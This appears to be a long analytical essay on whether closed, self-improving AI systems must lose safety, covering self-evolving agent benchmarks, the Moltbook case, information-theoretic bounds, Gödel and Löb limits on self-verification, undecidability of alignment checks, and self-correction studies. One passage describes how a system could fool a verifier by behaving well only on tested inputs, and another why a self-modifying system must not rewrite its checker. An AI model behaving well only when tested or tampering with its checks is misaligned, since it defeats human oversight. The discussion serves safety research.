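Other experiments suggest that safety can decline even when agents aren't isolated. *SEABench* (2026), a test of agents that modify themselves as they work, counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-evolving agents, compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not evolved. The pressures behind these failures included pressure to satisfy users, which is an outside influence. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks, and traced much of the decline to experience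 that favours carrying out tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites a computer-operating agent whose rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Feedback on task success evidently does little to preserve safety if it contains no information about safety.

### Whether the systems were isolated

The paper takes its case studies from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and treats the site as a representative closed system. In one example, many agents endorsed and elaborated the doctrines of a mock religion, "Crustafarianism", instead of correcting them.

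Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found extensive human influence on Moltbook. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were ambiguous. Timing is indirect evidence, but it gained some support after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again and the irregular posters came back first. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. About 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likewise concludes that the agents were following instructions that people had defined. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about isolated systems. The theorem also concerns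 models that retrain on their own outputs, whereas these agents were mostly reading and answering one another's posts.

A system can be isolated from one kind of information and open to another. The laboratory loops followed two published designs that originally had access to outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), one model writes questions and another answers them, and both search English Wikipedia. *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents query an external knowledge base and rewards them for matching the true answer. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* describes its own versions without these features, so the researchers may have removed them. If they kept the Wikipedia search, that loop had access to outside facts, and isolation can't explain the lower TruthfulQA scores. The loop would still have received almost no outside information about safe behaviour,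 since encyclopedia articles seldom bear on which requests a model should refuse.

### Where the impossibility proof falls short

The inequality allows information to stay constant. A system that keeps its standards in a file and never overwrites it loses none of them. Li and colleagues also describe preservation as the best possible outcome of a closed loop, though they expect finite samples and limited capacity to cause losses in practice.

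One remedy in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* relies on such preservation. An agent society would regularly compare itself with its original base model and return to an earlier checkpoint if it had moved too far. The base model was part of the system from the beginning, so the comparison brings in nothing from outside. If this works, an isolated system can stay close to its original standards. It may evolve less as a result, but the paper does not prove that it must stop evolving.

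Mutual information is also difficult to apply to a fixed standard, because a quantity with only one possible value has zero entropy, so nothing can carry information about it. The paper defines π* as one particular distribution. Taken literally, the inequality is then 0 ≤ 0 in every round, however the agents behave. To make it informative, we have to treat the standard as uncertain. We might suppose that people are equally likely to want a model to admit doubt or to hide it, and ask how well the model's state indicates which they want. This is a legitimate repair, and the bridge example treats the opening year in the same way. But the theorem then concerns how well an observer could infer the standard from the system, not whether the system obeys it. For example, a model that always gives the wrong one of two possible years carries a full bit of information about the right one.

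Wang and colleagues, who include the trilemma paper's lead authors, acknowledge that the bound doesn't describe how a loop uses the information it has. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose to 43.0% by round 4 and then fell to 28.9% by round 15, while the number of distinct correct solutions it found per problem dropped by almost half. This loop checked answers against the true ones, so even an outside source of correct answers did not prevent the decline.

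The claim that safety must get worse therefore depends on the coverage argument, particularly its assumption that missing behaviours decay. That assumption is about how models train and doesn't follow from the inequality. It also applies only to rounds in which the behaviour is missing. In the simple resampling model, a behaviour gains enough probability in the other rounds to keep its average the same, and some closed systems become safer while others become less safe. The divergence from π* still grows on average, but partly because it penalises lost variety, so a model that answered every dangerous request with the same polite refusal would score badly. The paper's formal corollary makes a weaker claim than its title, which is that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

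*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes the weaker, more defensible claim that when an agent produces its own data and its own evaluator, earlier guarantees about its behaviour are no longer proven, though they may still hold. The loop can even stabilise if each update changes the data only slightly. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

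### A judge that came to reject almost everything

A judge can drift even when the outputs it grades do not change. Li and colleagues saw this when training a model to decide whether responses met users' requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no independent list to check against, and each version was trained on the previous version's judgments. Its acceptance rate on the same responses fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything. Each criticism looked plausible on its own, so the drift could not be detected from inside the loop.

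A judge that rejects everything gives no information about which responses are good, so this is an extreme case of the loss that the inequality allows. Li and colleagues present it as the predicted outcome, but the inequality also allows the judge to stay as it was, and gives no reason to expect it to become too strict rather than too lenient. They report no acceptance rates, and the observation comes from a single variant in unfinished work.

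In another test, Li and colleagues had a judge grade 1,000 responses 16 times each against explicit requirements. All 16 gradings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses. Yet a model trained on this judge's rewards generalised well to new kinds of task. Li and colleagues explain that random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while a consistent bias accumulates. A judge with fixed standards may therefore be a better anchor than one whose standards change, even if its grades are less consistent.

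### How thinking makes stored information usable

The inequality compares amounts of information without regard to the effort needed to extract it. Zenil and colleagues show why effort matters with a list of 1,024 positions that contains a single 1 and is otherwise all 0s. The 1 is equally likely to be in any position, so locating it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, all of which are in the list.

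Now suppose a learner has time to inspect only 512 positions. Half the time it finds the 1 and gains 10 bits. Otherwise it knows only that the 1 is among the other 512 positions, which leaves 9 bits of uncertainty, so it has gained one bit. The average is 5.5 bits. For b inspected positions out of n, the formula is

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b).

If the learner inspects the rest, it gets all 10 bits, although the list has not changed. Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure can extract from the data with a given amount of computation. More computation can increase it, but never beyond the limit set by the data-processing inequality.

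A closed loop can improve a model's answers because the inequality limits the information in its weights, and its answers may carry much less than that. Suppose the training text said that builders began work on a bridge on 1 January 1933 and that the mayor opened it 600 days later. Asked what year the bridge opened, the model may still answer "1932" because it saw that year on more pages. If it works through the dates, it arrives at 24 August 1934. It can then train on that result and give the right year immediately. Its answers now carry more information about the bridge, though its weights carry no more than before. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training a small model on majority votes among its own answers raised its average mathematics score from 42.6% to 48.9%.

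*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for learners with limited computing power. One of its motivating cases is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the program's learning algorithm can be described briefly. By the classical measures, the trained program contains hardly any more information than that description, yet storing what it learned takes megabytes.

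Their definition begins with all the programs P that can model some data X within a time limit. It selects the one that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of this program in bits is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner.

Computation alone can increase both. Finzi and colleagues prove this for apparent randomness, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but it looks almost completely random to any observer without enormous computing power.

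The more telling evidence about structure comes from an experiment by Finzi and colleagues. They took rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once, and with another they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and extracted far more structure. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost identical and took the same amount of computation to run, so the computation spent generating synthetic data doesn't determine how much there is to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity doesn't measure relevance to any particular task. A model could learn a great deal from these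 rows without learning facts about the world, such as when a bridge opened.

### Logical truths and contingent facts

How much a system can learn by thinking alone depends on the question. A logical truth follows from what the system already holds, so proving it requires no observation of the world, though finding a long proof may take enormous effort. For example, 17 × 23 = 391 follows from the rules of arithmetic. A reasoner with unlimited time would never have been uncertain about it, so the inequality doesn't prevent a system from working it out.

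A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, given everything the system holds. If the training text contains nothing about a second bridge, the model can guess its opening date from what it knows about bridges in general, but it cannot work out the actual date by thinking longer. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish computational openness, the ability to search more deeply or consider new kinds of hypothesis, from empirical openness, the ability to obtain new measurements. They note that science continually alternates between the two.

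Many questions need both reasoning and contingent facts. The 600-day calculation yields a contingent date only because the training text supplied contingent premises. If the text had wrongly put the start of work in January 1931, the same valid reasoning would have led to August 1932 and made the model more confident in its error.

The argument for outside sources is strongest for facts that arise after the system is closed off. If a city shuts a bridge for repairs next year, a sealed system can at best predict the closure from past patterns, and even a perfect memory of the old facts will go out of date. This is partly true of values too. A system may work out that two of its rules conflict, but logic alone can't determine which one people would rather give up, because that depends on the people.

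### Whether the information must come from people

An online essay, *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, makes the much stronger claim that functional information stays constant or declines unless a conscious intelligence sustains it. It calls this a "principle of conservation of information". On this view, model collapse happens when human minds stop supplying meaning.

The essay relies on a 2025 paper by W. A. Dembski, who imagines a treasure hunter on a large island. The hunter has a small probability p of finding the treasure unaided and a larger probability q with a good map. Dembski argues that the probability of finding such a map is at most p/q, because finding the map and then the treasure is one way of finding the treasure, so the probability of doing both can't exceed p. If p is one in a million and q is one in ten, the chance of finding the map is at most one in 100,000.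 Searching for directions to the map is limited in the same way, and so on without end.

This constraint on probabilities is valid, but it doesn't depend on consciousness. Under the bound of Li and colleagues, a signal can add information whenever it is related to the fact in a way the system doesn't already know. A water gauge under the bridge meets that condition even when nobody is watching. The essay's answer is that designers put their intelligence into such instruments. But the gauge's designers did not know tomorrow's water level, so the information about it cannot have come from them. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of chess without knowing what strategies the program would find.

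A person who knows only what the model has told them about the bridge adds no information by confirming the model's date. They are another step in the chain, so the inequality applies to them as it does to a program. People can correct a model about the bridge when they have seen the archive or the bridge itself. When the question is what people want, they have information that no gauge or archive fully captures, because those facts are about them.

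## What Gödel's theorems say about a system that checks itself

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a closed system can have about the world. People often cite Kurt Gödel to argue that such a system can't verify its own reasoning either. In 1931 the logician proved that, under certain conditions, a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. From this they conclude that every AI needs an outside check.

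*No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, an essay on a personal website, concludes that "no self-certifying AI is structurally possible". *Why AI Alignment is Impossible Without an External Anchor* applies similar reasoning to the whole universe, claiming that it needs an observer outside it. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, likens Gödel's unprovable sentences to the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey. Haider infers that hard-coded commands can't fully control an AI, but a developer can leave that command out. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on what the theorems assume and prove.

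### The theorems and their conditions

A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. Gödel's theorems apply to a theory F that meets three conditions. F must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A program must be able to list F's axioms. F must also contain enough arithmetic. The first theorem requires basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and the second also requires some mathematical induction. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for all of mathematics, both contain enough.

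The first theorem states that F leaves some sentence G undecided, proving neither G nor its negation. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption. The second theorem states that F can't prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. A theory that doesn't meet the conditions on F can decide every sentence in its language. The theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication does so, because its language can't define the whole numbers.

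Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Write □P for the arithmetical sentence that F proves P. Gödel built G so that F proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose F proved G. A proof is a finite object that F can check, so F would also prove □G, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G. F is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Con(F) → G. If it also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F can't do.

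Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general:

if F proves □P → P, then F proves P.

F can prove "if F proves P, then P" only if F can prove P. The proof uses a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ (□L → P).

1. If F proves L, it also proves □L → P. Since it can check its proof of L, it proves □L as well, and therefore P. F can carry out this argument too, so it proves □L → □P.
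2. By assumption, F proves □P → P. Together with □L → □P, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so F proves L. It then proves □L, and therefore P.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case in which P is the false sentence 0 = 1. Consistency means that F has no proof of 0 = 1, which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If F proved this implication, it would prove 0 = 1.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies True(S) ↔ S for every arithmetical sentence S. If one did, we could write a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself. Since the language of arithmetic can define which arithmetical sentences F proves, the sentences F proves can't be exactly the true ones.

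### What a proof of one's own consistency is worth

Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. Among theories with enough arithmetic, only the inconsistent ones can do so. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore show that PA is inconsistent. The lack of such a proof is no reason to trust PA less, because anyone who doubted PA would also have doubted a proof that relied on it.

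A consistent theory can also be false. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add a false sentence about a bridge, such as "the bridge opened in 1932" when it opened in another year. The second theorem implies that PA even stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Checking a system from outside doesn't remove the limit. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency, and neither can any stronger theory that proves ZFC consistent. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* describes this as a regress, in which a self-improving AI that adopts a stronger theory to verify its changes meets the same obstacle in that theory. If this limit made a system untrustworthy, it would make the outside verifier untrustworthy too. People trust PA because its axioms seem obviously true and have never led to a contradiction, and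 those reasons are as good for someone working inside PA as for someone outside it.

A theory can also check much of itself. ZFC proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, it also proves that such a proof exists for every finite set. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, yet ZFC can't infer from the existence of these consistency proofs that all its axioms together are consistent.

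Some theories do prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed arithmetics weak enough to avoid the second theorem, and the essay *Trivial Mathematics as a Path Forward* presents them as a route to AI that can verify itself. These theories take subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, which blocks a step in Gödel's argument. For a suitable definition of proof, they prove their own consistency in about a line, because it is one of their axioms. Such a proof adds little, since the difficult part was showing that adding the axiom creates no contradiction, and Willard did that from outside the theories, using ordinary mathematics.

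### Why a learned model is a different case

The lack of a proof doesn't cause a system to drift. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and its axioms haven't changed. A program that nobody can prove safe will run the same code tomorrow unless something changes it. Sampling error removes a model's rare answers, and retraining a judge on its own verdicts can make it stricter, but neither process has anything to do with incompleteness.

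A language model isn't a set of axioms closed under proof, either. The bridge model may answer "1932" to one wording of a question and "1934" to another, but it doesn't go on to assert every sentence, which an inconsistent theory would do. A neural network is a program, so a formal theory can describe its calculations. Gödel's theorems limit what that theory can prove, but the particular fact someone wants to prove about the network may still be provable in it.

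*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) overlooks this distinction. It represents an agent as a formal reasoning system R with a predictive model, and considers the statement that the agent's predictions stay within a fixed error for all inputs and times. The paper infers that because R can't prove its own consistency, nothing guarantees that R can verify such statements. R can't prove every true statement of this form, but the unprovability of its consistency doesn't show which ones it can't prove. If the agent's task were to predict a clock that ticks once a second, for example, R could presumably prove the statement in a few lines.

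### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem that Löb's theorem causes for an agent that acts only on proof. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design will approve successors of the same design, like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that a bridge stays standing. The agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action achieves G. The agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

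1. The agent can't list the successor's future actions. If it could work them all out, it wouldn't need the successor.
2. It does know the successor's rule. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b achieves G.
3. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". In symbols, T must prove □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent would have to examine every possible action in advance, which is what it built the successor to avoid.

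The agent's later self also counts as a successor, so by this standard the agent can't justify leaving its later self in charge. Haider illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that must design a more powerful Deep Thought 2.0, and writes that proving a more powerful system reliable within a less powerful one leads to contradictions. But the obstacle arises even when both systems are equally powerful. It depends only on the strength of their axioms, so extra speed makes no difference.

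An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory add to the previous one axioms stating that its proofs are reliable. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor of the same kind. Starting from T₁₀₀ makes the chain longer, but it still ends, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

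*Working through a small tiling result* reduces the problem to a bot that is offered a chocolate. A bot counts as good if it takes the chocolate and admits only good successors. If the theory could prove that its own rule for admitting successors is sound, applying that result to a bot that refuses chocolate would, by Löb's theorem, yield a proof of a falsehood. The essay attributes the failure to requiring one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. It proposes that the bot instead prove in advance only that, whenever a new successor comes along, a proof of that successor's safety will exist.

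### Weaker forms of trust

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the obstacle by making the second agent an assistant that looks for proofs but does not act on them. The first agent acts on the proofs instead. It can check each one as it arrives, which is a finite task, so it need not trust everything the second agent might ever prove. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

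*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know what they know. Löb's argument depends on the step from □L to □□L (from having a proof of L to having a proof that one has it), and the paper's logic for belief leaves that step out. This suits fallible, human-like reasoners but doesn't help an agent that acts only on proofs in PA, because PA proves that step.

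Others replaced proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for a function P that gives probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P itself. They required that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. So if the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between 30% and 50%, it is certain that it does.

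This rule is just imprecise enough to avoid a contradiction with a sentence like the one in Tarski's proof. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 50%". If P(G) were 40%, the system would be certain that P(G) is below 50%, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 100%. If P(G) were 60%, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be zero. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 50%. The rule then allows the system to be certain that P(G) lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or in any narrower interval around 50%, but not to be certain which side of 50% it falls on.

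Christiano and colleagues proved that a suitable P exists, but no program can compute it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied a computable alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm works like a betting market on mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and each day the algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept pricing a long series of provable sentences at 0.6, for example, a trader could buy shares in all of them and profit as the proofs came in. The prices must therefore approach 1, and can do so long before the theorem prover proves the sentences.

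The prices in such a market come to reflect a good deal about its own reliability. If the theorem prover uses PA, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols" approaches 1 as the market runs, even as n grows every day. The price of Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1, so the market neither proves PA's consistency nor rules it out. Current prices also come to agree with later ones, in the sense that, given that a sentence's future price will be above 80%, the market's present estimate for it is at least about 80%. This is close to what an agent needs to trust its future self. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, without specifying when, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

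The *Abram Demski* page of the research-training programme MATS describes a project that models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to determine when the first should trust the second. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have proved that one design of agent sees no advantage in modifying itself, provided it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. That assumption removes most of the original difficulty, since such an agent can work out what its successor will do. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to avoid the assumption by using a learning agent whose errors shrink to zero on average.

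*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that weigh heuristic arguments and can revise their estimates when given a better one. If such an estimator is given an argument that a convincing case for a claim exists, it could raise its estimate before it has the case itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the estimate isn't a proof and the estimator can withdraw it. People trust ZFC in the same way, and would stop if someone found a contradiction.

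### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an initial program in which one part acts in the world and another searches for a replacement program, called *switchprog*, and a proof that switching to it will yield a higher value of the machine's utility function than not switching. If the search finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may include a new search procedure.

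The Löbian obstacle limits which changes the machine can approve. If a replacement is better mainly because of improvements it will later discover and prove, the machine can count those improvements in its favour only by proving that the replacement's proofs will be reliable. The machine generally can't prove this if both use the same axioms. It may still be able to approve a faster routine that provably gives the same outputs.

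A proof of improvement is also only as reliable as its premises about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that a proof-based agent must assume a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and that even computing a correlation between its actions and observations assumes a reliable memory. If the machine had an axiom that the bridge opened in 1932, it could prove that a program giving that date is better than one giving 1934.

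Proofs about the effects of large self-modifications are hard to find in practice, so recent systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code, which produces a family tree of versions. It found that a version's score on a programming benchmark is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so it measures that potential using all of the version's descendants. These systems avoid Löb's theorem because they don't claim to prove that their changes are improvements, but they need a benchmark that measures the right thing.

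### No general test for arbitrary programs

Other arguments concern verifying programs, whether from inside or outside. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some computable functions have and others lack. No program can correctly sort all programs by such a property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether its code is shorter than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

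Safety is usually a property of what a program does, and *The hard problem of hard alignment* shows how the theorem applies to it. For any program T and input x, we can build a language model that simulates T on x. The model writes a harmless sentence describing T's state at each step, and writes a sentence that advocates violence if T halts. A perfect test for whether a language model can ever advocate violence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

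*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument. If a perfect verifier of alignment existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong either way, so no perfect verifier can exist.

Haider concludes that perfect containment is impossible, drawing on a version of this argument by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) in which a superintelligent program may or may not call a procedure named HarmHumans(). The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. It rules out a test that gives a correct answer for every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Programmers also don't need to verify arbitrary programs. They can write a program together with a proof that it does what they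 intend, and use a proof assistant to check the proof.

Some recent papers apply similar limits to AI safety. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the programs that block undesirable prompts and let acceptable ones through. Again, the difficulty is in getting every case right. A guardrail that blocks every prompt it can't prove acceptable lets nothing undesirable through, but it also annoys users by blocking some acceptable prompts.

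*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures an item's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. It argues that any fixed, sound verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify every item that complies with a policy. Whether this limit matters depends on the policy. If the policy forbids digits, for example, a simple program can check a text of any length and complexity.

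*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the more moderate conclusion that self-improvement is limited but possible. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, and Löb's theorem rules out full certification of a successor. The paper instead accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Machines that always halt

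Melo and colleagues agree that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose building only systems that people can verify. A developer starts with components that have the desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. Halting is easy to preserve because each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Other properties may be harder to preserve. For example, two edits to a sentence can each leave it true but make it false when combined.

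If a model always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a program can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and have a judge function approve or reject each output. Alignment, as the judge defines it, is then decidable, but checking every input becomes infeasible as L grows. An input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

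Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest running the judge on each output as the model produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge accepts. With the city's record as the judge, the bridge model could still favour 1932, but users would see "I don't know" instead of the wrong year. The combined system is aligned by construction with respect to that judge, and nobody has to understand the model's internals. The check takes extra computation and leads to some useless answers. All the difficulty is then in writing the judge function, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining human values this way is the main problem in practice.

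The guarantee can also disappear when a developer puts the model in a loop. A language model that produces at most 1,000 tokens always stops, but an agent that keeps calling the model may not, and the judge may never receive a final output. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. A machine that halts on time can still do harm, and they are clear that halting only makes alignment checkable.

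### Whether safety can survive self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such restriction can make alignment verifiable for an AGI, understood as a system that can compute anything a computer can and rewrite itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search is infeasible in the worst case. But Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that an AGI may turn itself into any finite configuration, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no program can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. However, a developer needs a guarantee only for the configurations that a particular system can reach, and can design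 the system to limit which ones those are.

The central theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. For a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule changes the program's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification.

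That inference fails for the paper's own example. The property to be preserved is that a program answers every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one to input 0. If we know that a program has the property, we can easily tell that its next version will lack it. The undecidability comes from programs for which we don't know whether the property holds now.

The stronger claim does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a program counts as safe if it eventually answers input 0, and the modified version answers input 0 only after the old version has answered input 1. Knowing that the old version answers input 0 doesn't show whether it will ever answer input 1.

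Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can fool any verifier that observes its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all the others. This limits testing, but a verifier that reads the code can do better. For example, if a program's only instruction is to reply "I don't know", a short proof covers its replies to infinitely many questions.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But an AGI could be required to submit a proof of safety with every proposed change and wait for a checker to verify it. The checker needs no general intelligence, because it only has to follow the steps of the proof. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a system would have to give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex, and that waiting would make it less available.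 Those restrictions would reduce its capability and speed, but every later version would still be safe if the first version is safe, the checker accepts only valid proofs, and the axioms, the definition of safety and the description of the hardware are correct.

The system must not be able to rewrite the checker. If it could, it would have to prove a replacement checker reliable, and the Löbian obstacle would return. A fixed checker counts as an anchor even if it runs on the same computer as the AI and uses no stronger logic than the AI does, like the proof checker in Schaul's closed system. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem on self-modification may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, and that a system nobody can certify may still be safe.

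## Asking a model to correct its own answers

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. The simplest substitute is to ask the model to check its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. In their version, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in its context, without any change to its weights.

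This loop can't add information about the world, by the data-processing inequality, but it gives the model more time to use the information it has. After answering "1932", the bridge model might retrieve the fact that work on the bridge began in 1933, and correct its answer. It might also change a correct "1934" to a wrong year.

A model that revises its answer after a search result, a failed program test or a remark from a user has new information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures how much user feedback helps models fix responses with planted errors. Gemini-3-Flash fixed 81.7% of them without feedback, 84.9% when a simulated user said only that the response was wrong, and 90.9% when the user pointed out the problem without giving the solution.

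### When revision raises accuracy

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net change in accuracy as

(1 − a) r − a h,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. The better a model is at the start, the more it has to lose. On 3,270 yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it repaired 122 and spoiled 159, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At the same rates, revision would have helped a model that started below r/(r + h), or about 86.5%.

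### The 2023 finding

Several early papers reported that self-correction greatly improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that in some of these experiments, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. They repeated the procedure with and without this help on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

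| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the right answer | Revised once, unaided | Revised twice, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Stopping at the right answer sets h to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Even a model that can't judge its own answers would then improve. If the bridge model always starts with the year it rates most likely, its first answer is 1932. The program continues the loop, so the model can give its second choice, 1934, and the program then stops it. The answer is corrected because the program has the correct date.

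Without that help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suggest that asking a model to review its answer acts as an extra prompt, which can lead it away from its best response to the original question.

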